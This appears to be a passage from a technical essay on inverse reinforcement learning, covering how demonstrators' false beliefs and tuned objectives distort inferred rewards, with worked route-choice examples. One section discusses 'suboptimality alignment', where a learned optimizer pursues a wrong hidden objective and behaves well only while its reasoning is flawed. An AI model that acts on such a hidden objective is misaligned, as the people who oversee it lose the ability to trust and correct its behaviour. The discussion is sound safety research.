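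Whenever the demonstrator's beliefs differ from the learner's, there is at least one true reward that the learner gets wrong. Suppose a van driver believes that the chance of a jam on the motorway is 0.2, while the learner correctly assumes 0.21. Besides the usual costs, the driver gains 1,000 if the motorway is clear and loses 4,000 if it is jammed. At 0.2 the expected gain and loss cancel exactly, so the driver compares only the usual costs, 22 for the motorway and 25 for the side streets, and takes the motorway. The learner can't see the gain or the loss, and infers a reward by which the motorway is best. But at 0.21 the gain and loss average to a loss of 50, so the side streets are much better by the driver's own reward. If the two probabilities were even closer, larger gains and losses would have the same effect.

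Skalse and Abate's theorem requires the optimal policies to agree exactly. They write that if the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal, the learned reward's optimal policies will presumably be similar to the true reward's. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in exactly opposite order. The distance ignores shaping, S′-redistribution and scale. They prove that, however close the two sets of probabilities are, a learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal. The same holds for a wrong discount factor.

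These results concern the worst possible reward, and the formula for $\hat R$ shows what makes a reward so bad. For each state and action, the distortion is at most

$$\big|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \gamma \, d(\tilde P, P)\,\big(\max \tilde V - \min \tilde V\big).$$

Here $d(\tilde P, P)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\tilde P$ and $P$ assign to any event after that action, and the maximum and minimum are over the states that might follow. If the driver in the ordinary jam example believes the probability is 0.2 and the learner assumes it is 0.4, the bound is 0.2 × 35 = 7, which equals the actual distortion. For the commuter, the bound is 1 × 20 = 20, which again equals the distortion.

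When the reward depends on the next state, it has to go inside the averages, so $R + \gamma\tilde V$ replaces $\gamma\tilde V$. For the driver with the large gains and losses, a clear motorway is worth 1,000 − 5 = 995, and a jam is worth −4,000 − 40 = −4,040. The difference is 5,035, so an error of 0.01 in the probability distorts the reward by about 50. The distortion shrinks in proportion to the error about beliefs, but the learner cannot bound the distortion unless it knows how much is at stake for the person, which it may not be able to infer from behaviour.

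Limiting the differences between single-step rewards may not help much over long horizons. If those rewards differ by at most 1, the values of two states can differ by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An error of one percentage point in the demonstrator's belief about a transition probability can then distort the inferred reward by 0.99, almost the whole range. A planner that optimizes the distorted reward under the correct probabilities can lose up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distortion.

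Many errors do much less harm. If the commuter believed the back road took 25 minutes, she would still take it, and an inferred dislike of 5 minutes would not change the choice between these two roads. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about people led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better assumptions reduced them. Skalse and Abate still warn that researchers will never have a completely accurate model of how people act on their preferences, because such a model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

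Restricting the possible rewards may remove the worst cases, as Skalse and Abate point out, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Suppose the program considers only rewards in which the commuter dislikes every minute of driving equally. No such reward explains why she drives 30 minutes when she could drive 20, so the program has evidence that something is wrong. But it also could not represent a commuter who really does dislike the back road.

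A learner could also consider every reward that fits the behaviour and choose whatever does best in the worst case among them, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This protects the person only if the true reward is one of the candidates. If the learner has the correct travel times and assumes the commuter knows them, then under every reward that fits, she prefers a minute on the main road to a minute on the other route. Her true reward is not among these candidates, so preparing for the worst case among them does not protect her.

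### Comparisons and language models

False beliefs can also enter a reward when people compare clips of behaviour. Suppose the commuter watches two clips, one of a car turning onto the back road and one of a car staying on the main road. Both cars drive for the same time, but she prefers the second clip because she thinks the first driver has made a mistake. She is judging by regret, so a method that assumes she is comparing collected rewards will learn her advantage function instead of her reward. The back road gets −10 because she believes it is 10 minutes slower, and that number depends on all her beliefs about the rest of the trip, true or false.

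Knox and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, cite earlier evidence that regret predicts people's comparisons better than collected reward does. Unlike the exact advantage function, a learned one has errors, which can mislead a planner that uses it as a reward. In particular, adding the same number to every advantage value doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't determine that number. The number matters in tasks that can end early. If the values along some loop add up to more than zero, a planner can repeat the loop forever and never finish. If they add up to less than zero along every loop, the planner will finish even when it should carry on.

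Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared a simple rule that always takes the action with the highest learned score with a planner that treats the scores as rewards. One method did better than the other in 75 runs, and in 73 of these they had correctly predicted which, based on the best loop's total and whether the ideal behaviour ends the task. Adding clips that continued past the end of the task, where nothing more happens, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The simple rule avoids the problem altogether, and Knox and colleagues prefer it. But it doesn't use a model of the world, so a better model can't correct the person's false beliefs.

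Knox and colleagues apply this to methods used to train language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. These methods learn a score from people's comparisons of replies, then train the model to write replies that score highly. The methods treat each reply separately, even in conversations with many turns. That is odd if the scores are rewards, which are supposed to add up over a conversation, but makes sense if they are advantages, which already take the rest of the conversation into account.

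On this interpretation, a score also depends on what the rater believes will happen after a reply. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn, and the rater wrongly believes that butter helps. The rater wants the burn to heal and therefore prefers the reply that recommends butter. Training on the score then favours recommending butter, even if the language model could have predicted that butter wouldn't help.

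## What happens to a tuned objective when the model or the world changes

When a system works well, people may take its objective as a record of what its designers or users want. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The system behaves well.
2. It chooses its actions by optimising this objective under its model of the world.
3. Therefore the objective represents what people want.

The van with a motorway cost of 17 is a counterexample. It takes the right road by minimising a cost under a model, yet nobody thinks the true cost of using the motorway is 17. The argument also needs the premise that the model is accurate wherever an error would change the choice. Without that premise, good behaviour supports only the claim that this model and this objective together give good actions in the situations tested.

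Good behaviour is even weaker evidence about the objective if designers adjusted the objective until the behaviour was good. The 2021 paper *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports on how researchers chose rewards for self-driving systems. The researchers behind 8 publications described their process, and all had tuned the reward by trial and error until the system learned to drive satisfactorily. Tuning of this kind stops once the driving is satisfactory, whether the reward weights express what matters on the road or compensate for a fault elsewhere.

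### Three ways for a correction to go out of date

Gros and Zanon's tuned objective absorbs the discounted difference between the true average of the future cost $V^*$ and its average under the model. Replacing the model or the planner makes the model's average out of date, while a change in the world makes the true average out of date and usually changes $V^*$ in both averages.

The table shows how this applies to the van. The motorway has a stated cost of 10 and a tuned cost of 17, and the side streets have a total cost of 25.

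| Situation | Modelled chance of a jam | True chance | Correction needed | Planner's total for the motorway | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7 | 29 | 29 |
| Model corrected | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 36 | 29 |
| Cost moved to a planner that overestimates jams | 0.6 | 0.4 | −7 | 43 | 29 |
| Jams become rarer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 29 | 22 |

If engineers correct the model completely, the whole absorbed term is surplus. If they only improve the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3, half of the term is surplus. On an ordinary day the surplus does no harm, because the side streets are the best route anyway. But if roadworks raise the side streets' total to 32, the motorway is the better choice at 29, and the van with the old model takes it. With the corrected model, the planner puts the motorway at 36 and sends the van through the roadworks. In the shop, the same kind of change lost more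 than the tuning had gained, while the machine with quadratic costs lost only part of its gain.

A tuned objective moved to another planner still corrects for the first planner's errors, not the second's. For the planner in the third row, the right correction would subtract 7 from the motorway's cost, but the objective adds 7, so the total is 14 too high. A tuned objective can also be wrong for a planner that uses the same model but looks further ahead. Jain and colleagues' short-sighted car changed lanes because its tuned cost penalised driving in the centre of the lane, and a planner with a longer horizon would not need that penalty even if it predicted the car's motion in the same way.

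In the last row, the city has improved the junction, so the old model is now correct. With the correction still in place, the van takes the side streets at a cost of 25, when the motorway would cost 22. The correction can also become wrong while the chance of a jam stays the same. If jams become longer, so that the remaining cost after one is 50 instead of 40, and the planner's model includes this change, the correction should rise from 7 to 9, because the same error in the probability now has a larger effect on the expected cost.

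An engineer who reads the van's records won't notice that the motorway has improved, because the van never uses it. More generally, *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited records of a system's behaviour may not show how much of its loss comes from its model and how much from its way of deciding, since the answer can depend entirely on actions the system never tried.

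### Equivalent rewards under different dynamics

A reward learned from someone with perfectly accurate beliefs can fail in a similar way. Suppose the true reward is $r$ and the learner returns a shaped version of it, $r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(s')] - h(s)$, for some function $h$. If the dynamics change from $P$ to $P'$, one can rewrite the learned reward as

$$r_h(s,a) = \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[h(s')] - h(s)\Big] + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[h(s')]\Big).$$

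The part in square brackets is correctly shaped for the new dynamics, so it does no harm. The remaining term varies between actions and can change which action is best. This term has the form of an absorbed term, with $h$ in place of $V^*$, even though nobody made a mistake about the world.

The ambiguity is larger if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose the training data can't reveal S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any true reward, we can then choose any expected reward for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and some reward function will give those values in the new environment while looking identical to the true reward in training. In the van's case, a reward of 390 for meeting a jam and −110 for finding the motorway clear averages the true −10 when the chance of a jam is 0.2. At 0.4 it averages +90, so the van heads for the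 jams. The training data don't exclude this reward, although a person would reject it as absurd.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk by imitation, with a reward for matching an expert's states and actions. Such a reward depends on the dynamics in training, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a reward from a method that tries to separate out the shaping, it developed a crawling gait. Rewards can also transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

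### Suboptimality alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a more drastic case, in which training produces a system that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Training selects the system by its output and doesn't check that objective. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. A system that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises light, so selection by output can't favour either. This holds even though the rewards arrive only after the delay, which shows that they depend on the lamp.

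*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system suboptimality aligned if it has the wrong objective and behaves well only because of a defect in its reasoning, such as a lack of information or computing power. For example, a cleaning robot's objective might be to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot falsely believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed, so it cleans the room. If it learns that the dirt has only moved, it stops. More time to think could also end a system's good behaviour, because it may at first know only a simple strategy that happens to suit its designers, and later work out a complicated one that doesn't.

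As with absorption, the robot behaves well because its wrong model combines with an objective nobody wants. But Gros and Zanon's altered cost differs from the stated cost by an amount that shrinks as the model's error shrinks, while the robot's objective need not resemble cleaning at all. Correcting the model makes the van somewhat too reluctant to use the motorway, but it leaves the robot with no reason to clean.

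Either problem can appear only if learning removes the world model's defect but leaves the objective unchanged. This is routine in planners with separate parts, because engineers update forecasts and maps without changing the cost function. Some recent AI agents also keep learning about the world while in use. Zhu and colleagues list one that revises its predictive memory as it works, alongside others whose developers train the world model and the agent's behaviour together. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) studies planners that correct their world model after training. On one task, correcting only the part of the original model's prediction error that was the same for every action recovered 91 per cent of the improvement in planning. Since better predictions led to better plans, the objective there apparently didn't rely on the old errors. But part of that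 shared error was specific to one episode, so the correction for it could go out of date and harm later episodes if kept.

It is less clear what would happen in a single neural network that contains both beliefs and an objective. Observation gives a system a reason to change its beliefs but not its objective. For example, a full dust bag is evidence that dirt isn't destroyed, but not evidence about how much stuff there should be. Further training on results, however, could change anything in the network.

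One reply to this worry is that training would continue. If the robot stopped cleaning, its score would fall, and training would adjust the belief and the objective until it cleaned again. This is a good reply if somebody keeps scoring the system by the stated objective and can tolerate the failures in the meantime. Even then, training may restore the behaviour by bringing back the error. Suppose engineers correct the van's modelled chance of a jam to 0.4, leave the cost at 17, and then train both numbers until the motorway's total is 29 again. The result again depends on the units used for the probability. If the software stores it as a fraction, training ends at 0.2002 and a cost of 16.99, which undoes almost all of the correction. If the software stores it as a percentage, training ends at 37.8 per cent and a cost of 10.76, close to the truth. Training the model only on predictions prevents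 the objective's training from bringing back the error.

Hubinger and colleagues support the idea with examples but no experiments. It has also received little separate discussion. *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, an essay last updated in 2024, reports that a search of the forum LessWrong found no earlier post devoted to the version in which the system isn't deceiving anyone.

### Predictions that survive the wrong objective

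Some predictions can be right even if the reward behind them is wrong. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) ask when every reward that fits people's past choices predicts the same response to a change. They call such a prediction identified.

A simulated firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. Entering costs 9, staying in has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in 10 from scrapped equipment. An economist who sees only the firm's choices and variable profits can't recover all three numbers, so economists usually set one of them to zero. Both versions below reproduce the firm's choices exactly. The percentages are the chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

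| | True values | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Before any change | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10 per cent | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| New pattern of demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The effect of the 0.9 subsidy is safe to predict because the subsidy changes the entry cost by a known amount, whatever that cost is. A 10 per cent cut in the entry cost is the same policy in reality, but its predicted size depends on the estimated cost, and one of the estimates has the wrong sign. The effect of removing an option is also safe to predict, as long as the transition probabilities for the remaining options stay the same.

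Changes to transition probabilities generally aren't safe. The new pattern of demand is an exception because the firm can't influence demand and the economist knows how profits depend on it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied American farmland. They first assumed, as an earlier study had, that leaving a field without crops involves no switching costs. They then used land prices to estimate those costs, and the results led them to reject the assumption. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted that a fertiliser tax would have effects in opposite directions.

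*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states the same principle for other quantities that depend on the reward. These results assume that people's beliefs are known, and they offer less protection to planners with wrong models. If the motorway introduces a toll of 5, the van's planner correctly raises its total from 29 to 34. If it introduces a charge of 10 for drivers caught in a jam, the true total rises by 4 to 33, but the planner adds only 2 because it puts the chance of a jam at 0.2.

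Small errors are also less dangerous than the worst cases suggest. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if every option's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, choosing the highest score loses at most $2\varepsilon$, and loses nothing if the best option leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. Had the van's model been off by 0.05 instead of 0.2, the outdated correction would have been 35 × 0.05 = 1.75. The side streets lead by 4, which is more than 3.5, twice that correction, so correcting the model could not have changed the route. If models improve in small steps and somebody checks the results after each one, the harm should grow gradually enough to notice.

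That bound applies to the total score of each option, and over a long plan small errors in single steps can add up to a large error in the total. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of networks, such as agents connected to tools. It proves an upper limit on the planner's loss that grows faster than the planning horizon if errors spread through the network faster than discounting shrinks them. The limit is only a rough guide to what happened in the paper's simulations. Of the seven network shapes tested, the one with by far the largest estimated amplification never diverged in three runs, while a shape with about a tenth as much diverged every time.

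### Testing for a hidden correction

The most direct test is to keep the planner and the tuned objective, swap in a better model, and score the results by the stated objective. Zhu and colleagues define the model's effect as the true return the planner would earn with the real dynamics in place of its model, minus the return it earns now. The effect can be negative, since a model's error may happen to help a limited agent. With a tuned objective, the error helps because the objective was tuned to fit it. During the roadworks, the van's return is −29 with the old model and −32 with the true one, so the effect is −3. On an ordinary day the effect is zero, so the test needs varied situations. A negative effect doesn't prove that the objective absorbed the error, because the old model's error may instead have offset a short planning horizon.

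*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a swap of this kind. A game-playing agent uses a world model to predict the result of each candidate action, and a critic network scores each prediction by estimating how good the resulting situation is. With the same critic throughout, the agent scored 61.7 per cent with an untrained world model, 66.4 per cent with a trained one and 70.4 per cent with the actual results in place of predictions. Better models led to better choices, so there is no sign that the critic depended on a model's mistakes. At least part of the last gain came from an updated list of available actions that accompanied the actual results. With the old list, the agent scored only 65.3 per cent.

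If no better model is available, engineers can vary the chance of a jam in the one they have, simulate many days with different traffic on the side streets, and find the value at which the van does best by the stated cost. When the planner uses the stated cost, that value is 0.4, the true frequency. When it uses the tuned cost, the value is 0.2. If a planner does best with a probability other than the recorded frequency, it is compensating for something. The test requires a simulator or real trials, since the planner's own predictions can't be used to tell which setting works best.

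Engineers can also compare the tuned objective with the stated one. The numbers may differ only because of shaping or rescaling, so it is more informative to run both objectives with the best available model and look for situations where they lead to different actions.

These tests are harder when the model is somewhere inside a neural network. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers an agent's transition probabilities from its choices in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to reach more distant goals. But the method works well for agents that perform well on many such goals, and their models have few errors for an objective to absorb.

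Zhu and colleagues suggest that systems already in use follow a world model's proposal only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the possible error. In their tests on three tool-use benchmarks, the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an average success rate of 63.5 per cent without a world model, 50.8 per cent when it always followed one, and 91.6 per cent with this safeguard. The bound includes the gap between the true reward and the reward the planner uses, so calculating the bound for a tuned planner requires the stated objective.

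The other tests also need a stated objective, which may not exist when the reward is learned from people. In that case, the closest equivalent to swapping the model is correcting the person's beliefs. If the commuter starts using the back road after somebody tells her it takes 20 minutes, she had been avoiding it because she was wrong about the travel time, not because she disliked it.

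## Conditions under which beliefs and preferences can be told apart

Correcting a person's beliefs isn't always possible, but several theorems give conditions under which a learner can recover the reward without doing so. Each requires an additional assumption, or another kind of data besides the record of choices. Most also assume that the person knows how the world works, and they differ in how well they hold when she doesn't.

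### Knowing one half

A learner that knows a person's beliefs has far fewer unknowns left. If the person chooses in the softened way and believes the transition probabilities $P$, the rewards that fit her policy $\pi$ are, as before,

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + W(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[W(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for each function $W$ of the state, exactly one reward explains the person's behaviour and has $W$ as her softened value function. Her behaviour gives no information about $W$, so one number per state remains unknown.

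An anchor action can supply these numbers. This is an action $a_0$ whose reward the learner already knows in every state. Putting it into the formula gives

$$W(s) = R(s,a_0) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[W(s') \mid s,a_0\big],$$

which has a single solution because the discount factor is below 1. With $W$ in hand, the first formula gives the reward of every other action.

The $P in these formulas must be the probabilities the person believes. Cao and colleagues estimate $P$ by counting which states follow each action, and those counts converge on the true probabilities whatever she believes. If she is right about the anchor action but wrong about others, $W$ is still correct, and the reward for each other action is off by its own absorbed term. If she is wrong about the anchor, $W$ is wrong too, and the error can spread to actions she understands correctly. A good anchor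 is therefore an action whose results people know, such as staying at home.

A learner can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite. That study had to restrict the beliefs too, because choices may not determine them even when the reward is known. Suppose a server faces a deciding point, worth 1 if she wins it and 0 if she loses, and chooses between serving left and right with probabilities proportional to $e^{10p}$, where $p$ is her believed chance of winning with that serve. If she serves left 73 per cent of the time, she rates that serve 10 percentage points higher, but her estimates could be 65 and 55 per cent or 60 and 50.

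If she holds the same beliefs at every score, her serves on earlier points provide the missing information. The more confident she is about the deciding point, the more it matters to reach it, so the more she favours her better serve on the point before. She would serve left on that point 66.4 per cent of the time with the higher estimates and 65.3 per cent with the lower ones. Telling these two figures apart with any confidence would take roughly 7,000 serves.

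This method fails in the opposite way to the one that assumes correct beliefs. If the server avoids one serve because it hurts her shoulder, the method attributes her choice to her beliefs, so she appears to doubt that the serve will win the point.

### Restricting the reward

A learner can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action that led there. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published an identification result for this case in 2018. Cao and colleagues found its conditions imprecise about the role of actions, and too weak on some readings, so they proved a corrected version.

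If all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, a preference between two of them can come only from where they lead:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[W(s') \mid s,a\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[W(s') \mid s,b\big]\Big).$$

If these equations connect all the states, they determine $W$, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. In a deterministic world, they connect two states directly when the agent can choose between them from some state, and chains of such choices can connect other states indirectly. A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step only chooses between squares of the same colour, so its behaviour can't show how the white squares compare with the black ones. If it can also stay put, its choices connect the two colours.

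In a grid with 100 squares and 5 actions there are 400 equations for 99 unknowns. The extra equations help when the demonstrator has false beliefs, because there may then be no state-based reward that satisfies them all. For example, if the person who thinks the treasure grid's left edge leads round to its right edge steers the robot herself, she keeps pushing left at the left edge. The robot stays where it is, just as if she had told it to stay put, so any state-based reward implies that she would choose the two actions equally often. Her strong preference for pushing left therefore exposes the error. A learner that allows rewards for actions would miss the error and attribute her behaviour to a liking for pushing left.

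The commuter's error is harder to catch. She is wrong about how long the back road takes, and once she is on it she has no more choices to make. The learner can therefore fit her behavior exactly by concluding that each minute there is as bad for her as two minutes elsewhere. More generally, a state's reward can absorb any error that shifts the expected future value by the same amount for every action available in that state. Cao and colleagues suggest using the best approximate fit when no exact one exists, but a learner that does this without checking the size of the misfit will miss the warning it provides.

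Their results for tasks with a deadline include a case in which beliefs about the future drop out altogether. If nothing of value follows the last step, then

$$R(s,a) - R(s,b) = \log \pi_{\text{last}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{last}}(b \mid s),$$

and no transition probabilities appear. A tourist who tries a new restaurant early in the week may be looking for somewhere to return to. On the last evening that motive is gone, and the choice shows which dinner she expects to enjoy most. She has to know that it is the last evening, and she can still be wrong about the food.

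The last step only allows comparisons between actions available in the same state. To compare rewards across states, Cao and colleagues use earlier steps, assuming that the reward stays the same over time and that the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. These comparisons again depend on beliefs about the transitions.

### The same reward in several environments

A mouse in a maze always heads for location x. It may care only about x, or it may also like y, which lies on the way. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar example to show how a second maze can help distinguish these explanations. If the mouse goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it must value y, and the distances constrain how much.

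An experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs few environments to identify an agent's rewards. The paper's procedure first offers the agent pairs of states, and the agent shows which it prefers by staying or switching. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and another series of rounds finds the worst. The experimenter then compares every other state with a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Since one environment can test all the states at once, 100 states take about 21 environments for an accuracy of 1 per cent. The result covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, and it doesn't determine their scale or an additive constant.

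The gambles are lotteries with given odds, so the agent has to believe them. If it overestimates the chance of the good result by 10 percentage points, a state worth half the range will appear to be worth 40 per cent of it.

Even two environments can be enough, as Cao and colleagues show for softened choice. Each environment has its own unknown function, $W_1$ or $W_2$, but both must lead to the same reward. Setting the two expressions for $R$ equal gives, for every state and action,

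$$W_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[W_1(s') \mid s,a\big] - W_2(s) + \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_{P_2}\big[W_2(s') \mid s,a\big] = \log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

If the environments differ enough, these equations fix both functions up to constants, and therefore the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this that a computer can run, which is whether the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S| - 1$, one less than the number of unknowns. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid with 100 squares, changing how often the robot's moves went astray from 40 to 20 per cent was enough.

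All of this assumes that the demonstrator knows both environments. Suppose roadworks add 15 minutes to the back road, and a sign tells the commuter so. The drive now takes 35 minutes, but she thought it took 40 before the roadworks, so she now believes it takes 55. She takes the back road only when the main road needs more than 55 minutes, and a learner with the correct times infers that she dislikes the back road by the equivalent of 20 minutes. The learner inferred the same figure before the roadworks, so the second environment appears to confirm the first inference.

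If the sign instead gives the total of 35 minutes, and she believes it, she switches at 35. The learner infers no dislike on that day and a dislike equivalent to 20 minutes on ordinary days, so no single reward fits both. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem, under which a common reward either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant.

Let the absorbed term $D_i(s,a)$ be the amount by which the demonstrator's false belief distorts the reward inferred in environment $i$. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, the reward $R + D_1$ fits both environments exactly, and by the theorem the learner will settle on it. If they differ, usually no single reward fits both. New environments therefore expose the error only if the distortion changes between them, and it may well stay constant when people carry an old misconception into each new environment.

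Rolland and colleagues consider errors in the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities, not in the demonstrator's beliefs. They show how large these errors can be before a passed rank test becomes unreliable. With 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of at most 0.01 in each matrix, the second-smallest singular value must exceed about 0.025. More data can meet that requirement, but it can't correct the demonstrator's beliefs. They also suggest observing one expert while the world changes, which they think would suit economics and finance. This works if the expert notices the changes and adapts. Until an investor notices a change, the method would count the delay as a preference.

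Some rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the learner sees. If the weather changes by itself, for example, a bonus for every rainy day affects no decision. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of everything else. In one of their examples, a firm invests under random changes in productivity. With 400 states, identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the rank was only 552. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they recovered the weights exactly.

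A planner can often perform well in a new environment without knowing such hidden parts of the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the experts' behavior in the observed environments leads to the best policy in a new one if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid, four experts under different winds were enough to plan for any other distribution of winds. The guarantee still depends on the experts having known the wind they were in.

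Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which it observes demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then picks those where further demonstrations are likely to be most informative. After the first phase, the worst-case loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. A further loss can remain in an environment outside the set, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the others revealed.

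The tests used sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version of the method without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what simple cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

That inference is sound only if the expert knows that the goals are out of reach. A person who doesn't know would head for the nearest goal and get stuck at a wall, and the learner would conclude that she values the squares beside it. The mazes that are most useful for learning an informed expert's values may therefore be the most misleading when the expert is uninformed. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees still hold when experts are not optimal, but with an additional error proportional to how much those experts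 lose. If that result covers false beliefs, a harmless misconception would add little error, but the commuter's would add more because she loses 10 minutes to it every day.

### Comparing clips that show what happened

A demonstrator's action reveals what she expected, not what she thinks of the result. Marklund and Van Roy use data that can reveal both. People compare clips of behaviour, and each clip shows some of what the actions led to. In their model, a person who watches a clip of $T$ steps gives it the score

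$$V(s_T) + r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}),$$

called the bootstrapped return. It adds the reward collected in the clip to her own estimate $V$ of what will follow. The estimate may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, so false beliefs about the future have somewhere to go other than the reward.

Suppose the commuter compares clips of ten minutes of driving on each road. She thinks the back road leaves 30 minutes to go and the main road 20, so she scores the clips −40 and −30. A dislike of the back road would explain her choice equally well. Showing her both drives from start to finish distinguishes the two explanations. If she only cares about time, she scores the back road −20 and the main road −30, and her preference reverses. If she dislikes the back road enough to count its minutes double, she scores it −40 and still prefers the main road. More generally,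 when two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and only the rewards matter.

Marklund and Van Roy derive the model from two axioms about someone with an infinite time horizon. The first is that a reward function represents her preferences between lotteries over complete futures. She compares long-run average reward first and breaks ties by the total difference in reward. The second is that, for some policy and some transition probabilities, not necessarily the true ones, she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines beginning with that clip. In this imagined future, how often each state occurs in the long run must not depend on the starting point.

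Their alignment theorem is that some pair $(r, V)$ represents all her preferences between clips, and that in every such pair, $r$ also represents her preferences between complete futures. The proof subtracts the average reward $\bar r$ of the imagined future from the reward at every step, which makes the endless sum finite. The clip contributes its rewards minus $\bar r$ per step, and everything after it goes into $V$. Her beliefs affect the reward only through $\bar r$, which is a constant and so doesn't change any preference between endless futures.

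The second axiom fails if she believes in traps. Suppose she thinks a robot that enters the cellar can never get out, and that life in the cellar is worse on average. She then prefers any clip that ends upstairs to any clip that ends in the cellar, however much reward the cellar clip contains. No finite $V$ can represent this preference, and a learner that fits one anyway may account for part of her fear by lowering the reward for the steps that lead to the cellar.

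A milder failure occurs when people judge clips only by what they show, as if $V$ were zero everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding to the model an imaginary neutral state where everything is worth zero. The learned reward is then still correct for the real states.

The theorem also assumes comparisons between all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones, much like the impossible acts in Savage's theory. Real clips follow the real dynamics, so the ambiguity from potential shaping can return. If every action has one certain result and all clips start in the same state, adding $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and subtracting $\Phi$ from $V$ changes every score by the same amount, so no comparison changes. Clips with different starting states remove this ambiguity, as long as people don't make allowances for where the robot began. Marklund and Van Roy mention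 adding a term for the starting state to model such allowances, but when every action has one certain result, that term could cancel the effect of shaping and bring the ambiguity back.

The test used a 5 by 5 grid and two simulated people who both want the robot in the top right corner. One has correct beliefs about the walls, and the other thinks the robot can pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both people's comparisons of short clips that ended in different places. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 300 for each of the 50 numbers it had to estimate. Learning was slower when the estimates of the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

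The simulated people scored clips exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiment measures how much data the method needs, not whether real people score clips this way. Marklund and Van Roy also analyze what happens when the learner assumes the wrong scoring rule. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead to a correct reward.

| How people score clips | Learner assumes collected reward | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
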